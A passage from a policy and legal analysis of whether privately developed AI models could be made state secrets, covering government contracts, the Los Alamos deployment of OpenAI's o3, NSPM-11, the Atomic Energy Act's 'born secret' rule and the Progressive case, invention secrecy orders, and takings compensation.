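Congress could change this. Government Information Watch's *Fact Sheet 1* notes an exception for the unusual case in which Congress has authorised the president to make decisions with legal effect. The existing statute on access to classified information, in the U.S. Code (2014), is much narrower and requires the president to set procedures that bind government departments and agencies. *Fact Sheet 1* also notes that a later president can readily reverse an order, so a company that rebuilt its business around one might see the rules withdrawn after an election.

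A new order could still affect companies indirectly, through their contracts. ISOO (2025) explained in a notice on declassification that its guidance binds the public only where law or regulation authorises this or a contract incorporates it. The government could put the wider test into its contracts, and companies that wanted the work would have to accept it. This would cover many leading developers, but not those that chose not to sign.

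### How a contract makes work classified

The rules for contractors in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) cover classified information that a company receives from the government or develops itself. An AI company's own engineers can therefore create state secrets on its premises without a government official present.

If an intelligence agency wants a special version of the hacking model, the company first needs a facility clearance, an official finding that it is eligible for access to classified information. The government examines the company's senior managers and any foreign ownership, which could be a problem for an AI company that has raised money abroad. The people doing the work also need personal clearances, and the building and computers need approval if they will hold secret material.

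The agency attaches a security specification to the contract. This form states the highest level of classified information involved, where the company may work on it, and which guidance applies. The classification guide sets the level for each kind of information. For this contract, it might classify the list of foreign systems that the model can enter as Top Secret and the training exercises as Secret, and leave the existence of the contract unclassified.

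The engineers then apply the guide to what they write. Under current federal regulations in the eCFR, contractor staff have the same derivative classification duties as government staff. An engineer who notes that the latest version can now enter a certain foreign system has to mark the note Top Secret, while a note about a broken cooling fan in the same room is unclassified.

Cleared staff sign a nondisclosure agreement. According to an official booklet about the agreement, posted by The Black Vault, a website that publishes government documents, making the duty of secrecy a contract helps the government prevent disclosures or discipline people through civil or administrative action. The duty continues after a person leaves the job. AI researchers often move between companies, and one who had worked on the special version could take general skills to a rival but not the secret exercises.

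Engineers would find it hard to keep classified and unclassified knowledge apart. If they went straight from classified work back to the commercial team, they might use a classified method without noticing, or avoid an ordinary one out of caution. A company can reduce this risk by using separate teams, but then the commercial product loses some of the company's best people and the benefit of what they learn.

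### OpenAI's o3 at Los Alamos

The best-documented case of a commercial frontier model on a classified computer is at Los Alamos National Laboratory. OpenAI announced the agreement in *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US national laboratories*, saying it would work with Microsoft to put o1 or another of its reasoning models on the laboratory's Venado supercomputer. Scientists at Los Alamos and two other nuclear weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, would share it.

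Venado has 2,560 of Nvidia's Grace Hopper chips and spent its first year on open science, including work on materials and disease, before moving to a classified network in 2025. On August 28, the Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that it was running OpenAI's o3 on the machine for national security research, such as the study of how plutonium ages. The laboratory's director called this the first use of OpenAI's reasoning models for national security on a government supercomputer.

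The laboratory did not describe how the weights arrived. *The classified frontier* (2026), an essay from the newsletter Exponential View, says an OpenAI representative brought them in locked metal briefcases, with armed guards, in May 2025. The free portion of the essay gives no source for this, and the official announcements don't confirm it. The account is plausible because someone has to carry files to a computer that isn't connected to outside networks. Even if it is true, the armed guards don't show that the weights were classified, since a company might also use armed guards to move valuables such as gold.

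The laboratory does not say in its account who owns the copy or what the licence allows. On the published facts, the case looks most like the commercial licence in the table, because OpenAI had built o3 as a general product and the government did not pay OpenAI to build it as a secret one. The laboratory controls the computer, decides who may use it and can guard its copy as closely as it likes, but this does not stop OpenAI from offering the same model to the public.

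Moving the model to a classified network also added no secrets to the original weights. OpenAI had finished training them before the laboratory's scientists used the new installation, so the weights could not contain what the scientists later asked. This is the main reason the commercial original stays unclassified. Tuning can add secrets to the laboratory's copy, and use can add them to its records, but they do not reach OpenAI's servers unless someone transfers them.

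The scientists' work with the model can be secret. A calculation about plutonium in a warhead might fall under the Atomic Energy Act's rules, which take precedence over the executive order. If the laboratory trained its copy on such calculations, it would have to protect the tuned weights too. An OpenAI customer could use general knowledge to ask the public version a similar question without handling any government secret, although nuclear information raises separate problems.

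Feedback is one way secrets could get back to the company. OpenAI describes a wider collaboration in which researchers test its models on problems in their fields and give structured comments to inform future systems. This is harmless when the problems are unclassified. But a comment explaining why o3 was wrong about a warhead could be secret, and if OpenAI trained its next model on that comment, the secret might end up in a commercial product. Someone would need to check the comments before they left the classified side.

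### NSPM-11 and control of commercial models

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on June 5, sets out how the military and intelligence agencies should use AI. It relies heavily on arrangements like the one at Los Alamos. Agencies are to adapt commercial or open-source technology, and may customise models or develop their own where security or the mission makes a commercial product unsuitable. They had 120 days to revise their purchasing procedures to close the gap between the models available to the public and to national security staff. This goal is nearly the opposite of what Arnold wanted, since it assumes that the public often gets the best models first.

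The memorandum also directs agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that national security staff depend on. A company also may not materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic that year also concerned who sets the terms for military use.

On an isolated computer like Venado, much of this control comes from the installation, because the company has no connection it could use to switch the model off. If the company runs the model on its own cloud, the contract has to provide the control. For example, it might forbid the company to retire a version until the agency has tested the replacement.

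A clause that bars a company from altering the Pentagon's copy of a model gives the government control over a running system, but Executive Order 13526 requires control over information. The company can still sell another copy to a bank, so the clause would not make the weights a state secret. If the contract also let the government decide who else could have the model, officials could argue much more convincingly that the weights were under government control, even though the company had built them with its own money. This seems the most likely way for a privately funded model to become classified without a new law, but the company would have to agree to it.

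Companies may come under pressure to accept many government requirements. According to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), the policies in the memorandum will probably become contract requirements. The memorandum directs agencies, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against those policies, even if the companies are only subcontractors. Agencies may grant exceptions of up to a year. A classified annex was due by early September, so a company's uncleared lawyers may be unable to read some of the requirements.

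These distinctions will matter when agencies share models. The memorandum calls for exchanging data and models across multiple "enclaves", or separately secured networks. An agency could offer an untuned commercial model on all of them if the licence allowed it. But it could not put a copy tuned on Top Secret reports on a network approved only for Secret material. Even on a Top Secret network, it would have to deny access to the copy to anyone with no need to know what was in the reports.

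Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) reports that the memorandum also directs agencies to guard frontier models and data centres from foreign adversaries. The text itself is milder, calling for partnerships with "willing" companies in which the government could share threat intelligence, help vet staff and strengthen data centre security. A company that accepts this help can still decide for itself whether to sell its model.

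## The Atomic Energy Act, the Progressive case and the nuclear analogy

The Atomic Energy Act covers nuclear weapon designs and related data even when a private person works them out alone. It has no ownership condition like the one that keeps the hacking model outside the ordinary classification rules. Two Princeton researchers argue that the Act may already cover some AI models.

### What Restricted Data covers

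The Act calls this information Restricted Data. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) defines it as all data about any of three subjects, unless the government has declassified the data or moved them to another category:

- designing, making or using nuclear weapons
- producing special nuclear material, which mainly means plutonium and enriched uranium
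- using that material to produce energy

Information ordinarily becomes classified when an official decides that it should be, but Restricted Data is classified without such a decision. In a history of classification posted by the Federation of American Scientists, Arvin Quist explains that data fitting the definition are "born classified", and that the government can only release them or, since 1954, move them to another category.

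The first draft of the 1946 Act was narrower, and would have left basic research free and restricted only the related technical information. But legislators struggled to separate the two, and in early 1946 they learned that Soviet spies had sought atomic information in the United States and Canada. The final Act restricted nearly everything about atomic energy, and even ended nuclear sharing with Britain, a wartime partner.

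The 1954 Act, which is still in force, added weapon design to the definition of Restricted Data but loosened other rules. Congress wanted companies to build civilian nuclear power plants, so the Act let cleared people in industry receive Restricted Data. According to Mark and Scher, it also changed the test for declassification. The 1946 Act let officials release data only if publication would not adversely affect the country's defence and security. Since 1954 they have been able to release data that do not pose an "undue risk", so they may accept a small risk for a good reason.

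The Department of Energy, which runs the system, applies the definition more narrowly than its wording suggests. Its classification director can classify new information only after finding that disclosure would pose an undue risk, and may not classify it if there is significant doubt about the need to. The director must also consider whether the information is already so widely known that classifying it would damage the system's credibility. The department presumes that detailed weapon designs are secret and that basic science, in which it includes mathematics and engineering, is not. Once data are classified, however, they stay classified until someone declassifies them, even if they leak and no matter how much time passes.

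### When a private person makes the discovery

If a physicist with no government ties works out a cheaper way to enrich uranium, Department of Energy regulations require officials to presume the method is secret until they decide otherwise. Under 10 CFR 1045.90, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can decide to classify private work, and they must do so in writing and cannot delegate the decision. The department must then publish a notice in the Federal Register. The notice need not give any details, and it must protect the private owner's interests as well as national security.

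This procedure does not fit easily with the idea that the information was born secret. If the Act made the physicist's method secret from the start, the secretary's signature only confirms it. But if the method becomes secret only when the secretary signs, the physicist could arguably publish it before then. The regulation does not settle this, so a cautious physicist would assume that the method was already secret.

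The department adopted the requirements for a senior official's signature and a public notice in 1998, after public interest groups had criticised the classification of private work, according to Secrecy News' *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001). These safeguards are in a regulation, which is easier to change than an act of Congress. In May 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) issued a rule under which the whole regulation would expire in July 2031 unless the department extended it, though it said it would withdraw the rule if it received significant objections. If the regulation expired, private nuclear work could still be born secret under the Act, but without these safeguards.

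The government has rarely used this power on private work. The only known public notice of its use is from June 2001, when the Federal Register (2001) announced that the secretary had classified "certain elements" of SILEX, a method of enriching uranium with lasers. An Australian company had been developing SILEX since 1992, and the American company USEC bought rights to it in 1996. The owners did not contest the decision. Steven Aftergood, who wrote Secrecy News for the Federation of American Scientists, called the case unique, but published a correction after the director of the department's classification office told him of at least one other case, involving a different laser method. A former director also remembered that the government had treated some of the work of a company called KMS Fusion as classified in the early 1970s. Secrecy News also describes a 1972 notice that told anyone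 working on separating isotopes, the technique behind enrichment, to contact the government once a process had worked.

KMS Fusion was trying to produce energy by compressing pellets of hydrogen fuel with lasers, which has something in common with how a hydrogen bomb works. According to *Interview of Keith Brueckner* (Wellerstein, 2008), in 1969 security officials from the Atomic Energy Commission told Brueckner, the company's chief scientist, that the work was classified and that he must stop. He and the head of the company appealed to the commissioners, who let the work continue after a delay of a few months. In 1972, scientists at a government laboratory published ideas about laser fusion that Brueckner had not been allowed to discuss in his own papers, which upset him. He still remembered the commission as strict but fair, though Wellerstein notes that letters from the time give a less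 friendly impression.

In this case, the commission decided what a private company could publish while its own laboratories were competing with that company. The same problem could easily recur with AI. The work wasn't purely private, though, because Brueckner had received a government grant and had known how the hydrogen bomb worked since 1953.

Secrecy did not rule out commercial use of either technology. KMS Fusion continued its research, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission later licensed General Electric-Hitachi to build a plant in North Carolina that would use the secret SILEX process, as FAS reports.

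### *United States v. Progressive*

None of these owners took the government to court. The one case to test the born secret rule against free speech involved a magazine article. Howard Morland, a freelance writer with no access to classified documents, spent months interviewing scientists and Department of Energy employees and reading public sources about the hydrogen bomb. He wrote up his conclusions for *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, as "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It". He wanted to show that secrecy was keeping the public out of the debate over nuclear weapons.

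The department learned of the article before publication and asked the magazine not to print the technical parts. When the editors refused, the government sued in March 1979. It conceded that much of the information was public, but argued that the article combined "certain concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". By this reasoning, a combination of public facts could be secret. The government also pointed out that the Act lets the attorney general ask a court to stop anyone who is about to break it.

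Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction, an order that blocked publication until the court could hear the full case. He thought the article might help a medium-sized country get a hydrogen bomb sooner, though he accepted that it was not a do-it-yourself guide, since building one takes a large industrial effort. He reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would seriously damage the freedom of the press, but wrongly allowing it might contribute to a nuclear war.

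The injunction lasted less than six months. While the magazine's appeal was pending, Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who had been following the case, set out much of the same information in a letter to a senator and sent copies to newspapers. The *Press Connection*, a small paper in Wisconsin, published it on September 16, 1979. The government dropped its case the next day, so the appeals court never ruled on whether Warren had been right. *The Progressive* printed Morland's article that November.

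### The Pentagon Papers standard

Warren's order was a prior restraint, a government ban on speech before it takes place. American courts presume that such bans are unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Its unsigned opinion held only that the government had not met its heavy burden. The best-known statement of what the government would have to prove comes from a separate opinion by Justice Potter Stewart, which one other justice joined. Under his standard, publication must "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people. Mark and Scher mistakenly attribute these words to the unsigned opinion. Lawyers often treat Stewart's phrase as the test, although a majority of the court did not adopt it in that case.

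Warren thought his case differed from the Pentagon Papers case. The Pentagon Papers described past events, and the government had not shown convincingly that publishing them would do harm. No statute had authorised an injunction against their publication, whereas the Atomic Energy Act authorised injunctions against disclosing Restricted Data.

Morland's article still does not seem to have met Stewart's test. Any harm was far from certain and would have come years later, after a foreign government had built the factories and tested the weapon. Warren relied on the size of the possible harm to make up for its low probability. This is a reasonable way to think about risk, because a 1% chance of killing a million people means 10,000 expected deaths. But a 1% chance does not satisfy the word "surely", and a court that took Stewart's words literally would have let the magazine publish.

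Suppose the government asked a court to stop the maker of the hacking model from publishing its training recipe. The government could show test logs in which the model broke into networks, so the danger would not be purely speculative. But the recipe would harm someone only after a reader had obtained chips, trained a model and used it in an attack. The government would probably lose under Stewart's test but might win under Warren's reasoning.

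Warren's decision is a weak precedent. Mark and Scher say it does not bind courts outside the original court's jurisdiction, and a district judge's ruling does not bind other judges in the same district either. The ruling was also preliminary, made before a full trial. Government lawyers can cite it as the only time a judge has enforced the born secret rule against a publisher, but a future judge may find it persuasive or ignore it. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the rule is constitutional.

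Marking research as secret does not by itself lead to a test of this kind. Mark and Scher point out that the Pentagon Papers were already classified when the newspapers got them, and that the restraint began only when the government went to court. An AI secrecy law could remain in force for decades without a ruling, as the Atomic Energy Act has, if companies obey it and officials avoid cases they might lose.

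### Whether the Act already covers some AI models

Zhang and Henderson argue in *AI “Born Secret”?* that the Act could already apply to a model that can provide nuclear weapon designs. They start from the rule that information is Restricted Data even if someone derives it independently from public sources. If a chatbot assembles public physics into a workable bomb design, as Morland did in prose, its answer may therefore be Restricted Data, and the developer may be responsible for communicating it. They think courts would probably agree, and add that the Secretary of Energy or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could subpoena a developer to examine what its model produces.

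They cite John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed an atomic bomb on paper in 1976 using only public information. They say the government classified his work, and they argue that a similar result becomes more likely as models approach the abilities of a physics student. Today's leading models are well past that level, so this part of the argument is now stronger.

The argument that a model's answer could be Restricted Data seems sound, because the definition covers "all data" about weapon design, with no exception for machine-generated data. It is less clear who has communicated the data. The regulation's definition of a person includes companies but not software, so the government would have to show that the developer, or perhaps the user who asked, was responsible for the answer.

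Zhang and Henderson suggest that open weights might be born secret if people can retrieve the nuclear information from them, because anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards. With a closed model, the developer can filter the answers, so perhaps only the answers would be secret. This is a sensible way to distinguish the risks, but it does not fit the regulation very well. The regulation separates information, meaning facts or knowledge, from "classified matter", meaning anything physical or electronic that contains or reveals classified information. A file of weights that can produce a secret design looks like classified matter with or without a filter, just as a secret blueprint stays secret in a locked drawer. A filter affects whether the company has communicated the design, and whether it meant to. If the argument works for open weights, it probably works for closed ones too,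 and a company could be storing classified matter on an ordinary commercial server.

Zhang and Henderson also raise the possibility that only the weights that hold the nuclear information are secret. No one can yet reliably separate those weights from the rest, so in practice the government would have to treat either the whole model or none of it as secret.

The required state of mind is a bigger obstacle. The Act punishes people who communicate Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States, or with reason to believe that someone will use the data to injure it. Zhang and Henderson argue that Warren largely assumed that the second condition was met once he had decided the article was dangerous. They add that AI companies have publicly warned about nuclear risks from their own models. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic wrote that models were substantially closer to posing real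 risks in areas including nuclear weapons.

A general warning of this kind is much weaker evidence than the government had in 1979. Before the lawsuit, officials had told the editors of *The Progressive* that the article contained Restricted Data. A company that says future models might be dangerous has not learned that a particular model can reveal a particular secret. Warren was also deciding only whether to stop publication, whereas prosecutors in a criminal trial would have to prove the required state of mind beyond a reasonable doubt.

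This could change quickly if the government tested a model, found that it produced secret design information and told the company. If the company then published the weights anyway, it would struggle to claim that it had no reason to expect harm. But this also gives a cautious company a reason not to check its models for such information. Zhang and Henderson want the government to publish clear thresholds and guidance for developers, which would reduce the problem. They also doubt that restricting information is the right tool if ordinary people can use AI to reconstruct nuclear secrets.

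No known notice classifies an AI model under 10 CFR 1045.90. Even if the whole argument is right, it applies only to nuclear information, so the hacking model would fall outside the Act unless it also contained information on how to build a nuclear bomb.

### Testing models for nuclear knowledge

A company cannot easily check whether its model can output nuclear secrets, because its staff aren't supposed to know them. People with access to Restricted Data can recognise an answer that contains secrets, but the regulation forbids them to confirm that something in the open literature is secret or accurate.

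Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Department of Energy agency that maintains the nuclear arsenal, found a way around this. In April 2024 the agency began testing Anthropic's Claude models for knowledge that might help someone build a nuclear weapon. Government specialists could ask the questions and judge the answers in a classified setting, and the detailed results have stayed secret.

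In August 2025 Anthropic announced that the two had also built a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmless and worrying ones. The agency supplied a list of warning signs, written so that it could be shared with engineers without security clearances. Anthropic built the classifier from this list and tested it on artificial conversations, since real ones about building bombs are rare and private. It reported 96% accuracy in early tests and began using the classifier on real traffic. The accuracy figure alone does not show how well the classifier works in practice, because if only one conversation in a million is dangerous, even a small rate of false alarms would produce far more false alarms than correct ones.

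The arrangement kept the secret knowledge inside the government while the company continued to sell its model. It depended on the government having a body of nuclear secrets to test against. In hacking, by contrast, many of the best specialists work in private companies, and the relevant facts change whenever someone finds or fixes a flaw.

### A similar law for AI

Mark and Scher find no existing authority for the government to classify private AI research in general. They conclude that Congress would have to pass a new law, because under the major questions doctrine courts expect Congress to clearly authorize agency decisions of great economic and political importance. To support using the Atomic Energy Act as a model, they note that only nine states have nuclear weapons and that no non-state group is publicly known to have one, though they say secrecy's contribution may have been indirect.

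The strongest reason to copy the Act is timing, since a born secret rule applies before any official has heard of a dangerous method. Ordinary rulemaking would be much too slow. Mark and Scher describe a process with a White House review of up to 90 days, a public comment period of 30 to 60 days and a second review of up to 90 days. These steps could take 210 to 240 days, not counting the time to draft the rule and answer comments. The computing needed for a given language ability has halved in about the same time. They propose that Congress exempt an AI agency from much of this process.

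The definition would be much harder to write for AI. If Congress copied the Act and restricted all data on the design or training of models that can break into well-defended networks without human help, the whole training recipe for such a model would be secret, including the parts that are useful for ordinary products. The Department of Energy limits this problem in its own field by presuming that mathematics and engineering are unclassified. The same presumption would exempt most of an AI training recipe, which consists largely of mathematics and engineering. The legislators of 1946 faced a similar difficulty and restricted almost everything, which was possible because almost nobody outside the government was doing nuclear work.

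Such a law would also have to survive a court challenge. Mark and Scher think banning the publication of AI research would be a classic prior restraint and that the government would need hard evidence of danger. Whether a model's weights count as speech is a separate question.

### How far the comparison with nuclear weapons holds

Someone who steals a bomb design still needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium to build the bomb, and both are difficult to make and fairly easy to guard. Someone who obtains the weights of the hacking model needs only computers, which companies sell and rent all over the world. Supporters of secrecy can reply that frontier training takes thousands of scarce chips, and Mark and Scher suggest that chips might play the role of nuclear material. The comparison holds only for a while, because the number of chips needed for any given ability keeps falling, whereas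 a bomb still needs roughly as much plutonium as it did decades ago.

The lack of a scarce material makes the information more important to protect, because little else would stop a thief from getting a working system. It also makes secrecy less likely to last, because anyone with enough computers can experiment until they find the same method.

The two industries also differ in size and in what they sell. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) described the number of private organisations with access to Restricted Data as very small. AI companies sell to banks, hospitals, schools and the general public. The SILEX licence shows that a company can sell the product of a secret process, and an AI company could likewise sell answers while keeping its weights and recipe secret. But an AI company's customers can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation,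 while a power company that buys enriched uranium learns almost nothing about the lasers used to enrich it.

In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, published in September, Gibbons (2026) argues that the nuclear comparison is misdirecting AI policy. She notes that it has become the most popular comparison for AI, and that the energy secretary called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Among other things, she examines who makes the dangerous decision. An American president alone can order a nuclear launch, which does harm within about half an hour, whereas the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that does harm later and indirectly, when other people misuse it. She quotes two other analysts who argue that nuclear weapons have no equivalent to releasing a powerful, general-purpose technology to the public. She still finds the comparison useful as a warning against giving one person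 so much responsibility.

Classification would do little about that last concern. It would move the decision from a few company executives to a few officials, who would make it in secret.

The best reply to Gibbons is that a secrecy law does not depend on AI being like a bomb. The Atomic Energy Act controls who may receive information, not who may launch a missile. If the main danger of AI comes from releasing a model that anyone can misuse, a law that restricts release targets the right decision. This answers her point about launch authority well, but it supports requiring a licence to release models at least as well as it supports classification. The government could bar a company from publishing the hacking model's weights and still let its researchers explain how they cleaned the training text.

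## Invention secrecy orders and compensation for owners

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 also lets the US government withhold a patent and forbid the applicant to disclose the invention, even if no public money went into it. A patent applicant must describe an invention well enough for a skilled person to make and use it, so publishing a patent for a weapon would show others how to build it.

### From patent application to secrecy order

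Suppose the maker of the hacking model applies to patent part of its training recipe, a method of generating practice break-ins. Patent Office staff first compare the application with a list of sensitive technologies drawn up with the defence agencies. The current list is secret. A 1971 version posted by the Federation of American Scientists included inflatable rafts (Nestor, 2026, *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*) and solar generators more than 20% efficient. The government has released later versions almost entirely redacted, so the company could not know in advance whether its method was listed.

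If Patent Office staff think disclosing an invention might harm national security, they show the application to the defence agencies. An agency head who decides that disclosure "would be detrimental to the national security" notifies the commissioner of patents, who must then issue a secrecy order. The U.S. Code's *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country* requires only possible harm if the government has a property interest in the invention. Unlike the classification rules, neither test requires the official to describe the damage.

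According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy*, the mildest secrecy orders forbid only export, while the strictest require secure storage and forbid all disclosure. Under an export-only order, the company could still explain its method to an American bank. An applicant who breaks an order risks prison and can lose both the patent and any claim to compensation.

An order lasts for one year, but the commissioner must renew it whenever the agency decides that the national interest still requires secrecy. Orders don't need renewal during a war or a declared national emergency. The emergency Truman declared in December 1950 kept some orders in force without review until March 1979, according to *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (House Committee on Government Operations, 1980).

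An applicant can petition the Patent Office to lift a secrecy order and then appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Only three appeals reached the Commerce Department between 1958 and 1980, and in each case the order ended before the secretary ruled. Abandoning the patent application does not end an order.

New invention secrecy orders rose sharply in 2024, mostly at the request of the Navy and Air Force, according to Patent Office counts in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*.

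| Fiscal year | In force at year end | New orders | Orders lifted | New orders on private inventors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 8 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 0 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 6 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 27 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 40 | 0 |

Private inventors received 76 of the 674 new orders in these five years, or about 11%. *Your patent sucks*, a short video by the patent attorney Hansen (2026), gives 6,543 orders in force and 18 new ones on private inventors for fiscal year 2025. He does not cite a source, but the figures are plausible.

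### The Davida and Nicolai orders

In 1978 the National Security Agency (NSA) obtained orders on two civilian encryption devices, and the Patent Office lifted both within six months.

George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, designed a cipher device with help from a government research grant. The university's research foundation applied for a patent in October 1977, and a secrecy order arrived by mail the following April without explaining the danger. Davida first heard about the order by telephone, while students waiting to see him listened. He had to name everyone who had received his technical report, though his department's secretary might have sent it to anyone who asked.

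Newspapers across the country reported the story, and the Patent Office lifted the order in June. The NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, called the order a bureaucratic error because the material had already appeared in the open literature. A middle manager had requested it, and nobody inside the agency was in a position to challenge it. After the publicity, Inman set up a higher-level committee to review such requests, which found the order unwarranted.

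Inman personally approved the order on the other device, the "phasorphone", a voice scrambler invented by Carl Nicolai and his partners. Time put its cost at about $100, far less than existing scramblers, and reported that the inventors had turned down research contracts and consulting work from the NSA. According to a declassified agency history quoted in a reader's comment on Schneier on Security's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021), two NSA directorates opposed secrecy. One official argued that so many similar systems were public that it was "too late to try to close the door". The agency's operations staff disagreed, and Inman sided with them.

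Nicolai publicly accused the NSA of trying to limit Americans' privacy, and the Patent Office lifted the order in October 1978. The House Committee on Government Operations gave no official reason for the reversal, but the publicity and the agency's doubts probably contributed. Inman later complained that the order had helped the inventors market their scrambler, since customers could assume that anything the NSA wanted to restrict must be good.

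### Why the Act misses most AI work

Inman also said that if Davida had published in an academic journal, "there would have been no question of a secrecy order". The Act applies only when somebody files for a patent. If the maker of the hacking model keeps its training recipe as a trade secret, the Act does not apply to the recipe. Companies also do not normally seek patents on weights, which are the product of a particular training run.

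An AI company has good reasons not to file a patent application. A patent would publish the method and eventually expire, while a trade secret can last as long as nobody discovers it. The Invention Secrecy Act therefore leaves out much of the know-how that Aschenbrenner and Arnold most wanted to protect.

Even when a developer files for a patent, a secrecy order has limited reach. A rival that independently found the same way to generate practice break-ins, and didn't know about the order, could publish the method. Nestor also notes that patent law lets inventors file up to a year after publishing, by which time secrecy may be pointless. Publishing before filing is common in AI research.

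The published counts list orders by agency and severity but not by subject, so they don't show how many cover machine learning. The NSA requested two new orders in 2024, after none in the previous four years, but these could be about anything in its field.

Secrecy News (2012) reported that the Patent Office, at the direction of Congress, was considering widening the Invention Secrecy Act to allow secrecy orders that protect "economic security" from foreign competitors. The proposal, which did not concern AI, would have covered more subjects, but orders would still have depended on a patent filing. To cover AI properly, Congress would have to make people report discoveries they did not want to patent, which would bring the law much closer to the Atomic Energy Act. In 1978, Inman wanted similar powers over cryptography.

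### What inventors have received

The Act entitles applicants to compensation for damage caused by an order and for the government's use of the invention. They can claim from the agency once the Patent Office has found the invention patentable, even while it remains secret, and sue if they are dissatisfied. Or they can wait for the patent and sue directly in the Court of Federal Claims. Davis, a judge who interpreted this clause, called its text "somewhat baffling".

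Few inventors have received much compensation. The Defense Department told the House Committee on Government Operations that it had received 29 claims since 1945, a period in which the military requested tens of thousands of secrecy orders. It had denied ten claims and settled eight, five of them only after the inventor sued. The telephone company ITT received $1 million and a licensing deal in 1961, and General Electric received $1.275 million in 1977. Both payments were largely for the government's use of radar inventions, so they are a poor guide to compensation for secrecy alone.

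Courts have required owners to prove an actual loss. In *Constant v. United States* (1982), Judge Seto dismissed a claim over a 15-month order on a radar system for identifying vehicles. The inventor said he had lost loans and customers because of the order, but two banks had refused him loans without mentioning it, and the railways were already installing a rival system. In *Linick v. USA* (2012), Judge Wheeler rejected a $2.5 million claim over three orders on guided munitions. Linick had earlier sold related patents to the Swedish company Bofors for $2 million, but he had found no serious buyer in the five years before the first order. The Army did not want the inventions for itself and sought only to keep them from others.

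These decisions seem reasonable on their facts, but the rule is hard on new inventors because the order forbids the conversations that would show whether anyone wanted to buy their inventions. The Federation of American Scientists records a $63,000 settlement in 2015 for Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic, who had invented a way to protect aircraft from heat-seeking missiles. Financial Advisor's *Congratulations, Your Genius Patent Is Now a Military Secret* calls it a rare case of the government paying private inventors for a secret application.

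The maker of the hacking model could prove a loss far more easily if it already had customers, because it could produce signed contracts and sales figures. If it had not filed a patent application, though, it would have no claim under the Act and would have to rely on the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for property it takes.

### Whether classifying a model is a taking

In 1978 the Justice Department was unsure whether the Fifth Amendment protected cryptographic ideas. The Supreme Court partly answered the question in 1984, when it held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* that trade secrets protected by state law are property under the Fifth Amendment. Monsanto, a chemical company, had given the Environmental Protection Agency secret test data so that it could sell pesticides, and a new law let the agency disclose some of the data and use them to assess rivals' products.

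Whether the government had taken Monsanto's property depended on what the company could reasonably expect when it submitted the data. Between 1972 and 1978 the law promised confidentiality, so breaking that promise could be a taking. From late 1978 Monsanto knew the new terms and submitted data anyway, so it had no claim for that data.

The weights and recipe of the hacking model would very probably count as property under this ruling if the company had kept them secret. But Monsanto complained that the government would disclose its secrets, whereas classification would protect the company's secret and prevent the company from selling it. If officials passed the recipe to a rival contractor, the case would look much more like Monsanto's.

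A ban on sale is harder to treat as a taking. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the Supreme Court held that a regulation that removes all economic value from land is normally a taking, but added that owners of other kinds of property should expect that new rules might make their goods worthless. An AI company therefore could not count on winning compensation even if a secrecy order stopped all sales.

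For a partial loss, courts use the three factors from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978): the economic effect, the owner's reasonable investment expectations, and the character of the government's action. The company would have a good argument if it had spent heavily on the model and was already selling it when the order came. Its argument would be weaker if it could still sell to the government, or if the order lasted only a few months.

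The government could argue that it was preventing harm and taking nothing for itself. Courts have often accepted this argument. In 1958 the Supreme Court refused compensation to the owners of gold mines that the government had closed during the Second World War to free up miners and equipment. In 1979 it upheld a ban on selling eagle feathers, partly because the owners could still keep them or exhibit them for a fee. Similarly, the company could still use the hacking model to test its own network. The argument would be less convincing if an intelligence agency began using the classified model.

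Government lawyers could also argue that the company should have expected secrecy, since AI developers have warned for years that their models may become dangerous. This argument would be strongest against a company that began training after Congress had passed an AI secrecy law. A company that began earlier could point to the June 2026 executive order, which explicitly requires no licence to release a model. It could also cite *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), in which the Supreme Court treated selling raisins as ordinary commerce, not a special benefit for which the government could demand part of the crop. But the raisin growers had to hand over their goods, which is a much clearer taking than a ban on selling them.

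On balance, a company would have a serious claim for compensation if its model was already on sale, but a doubtful one if it trained the model knowing that a secrecy law applied. Winning would bring the company money but would not lift the secrecy order.

### Putting a price on a classified model

Courts usually award what a willing buyer would have paid a willing seller at the time of the taking. They don't normally award lost profits as such, but they can use expected income to estimate that price. In this invented example, the company expects three years of profits before newer models make its hacking model obsolete. Under the order, it can sell only to cleared government customers. The last column divides the loss by 1.2 for each year of waiting, because a buyer would pay less for distant and uncertain income.

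| Year | Profit with open sales | Profit under the order | Loss in today's money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $600 million | $100 million | $417 million |
| 2 | $300 million | $50 million | $174 million |
| 3 | $100 million | $20 million | $46 million |

The loss is $637 million, about 83% of the model's value. If the company had spent $400 million on training, it might cite that figure too, but a buyer cares about future income, not past costs.

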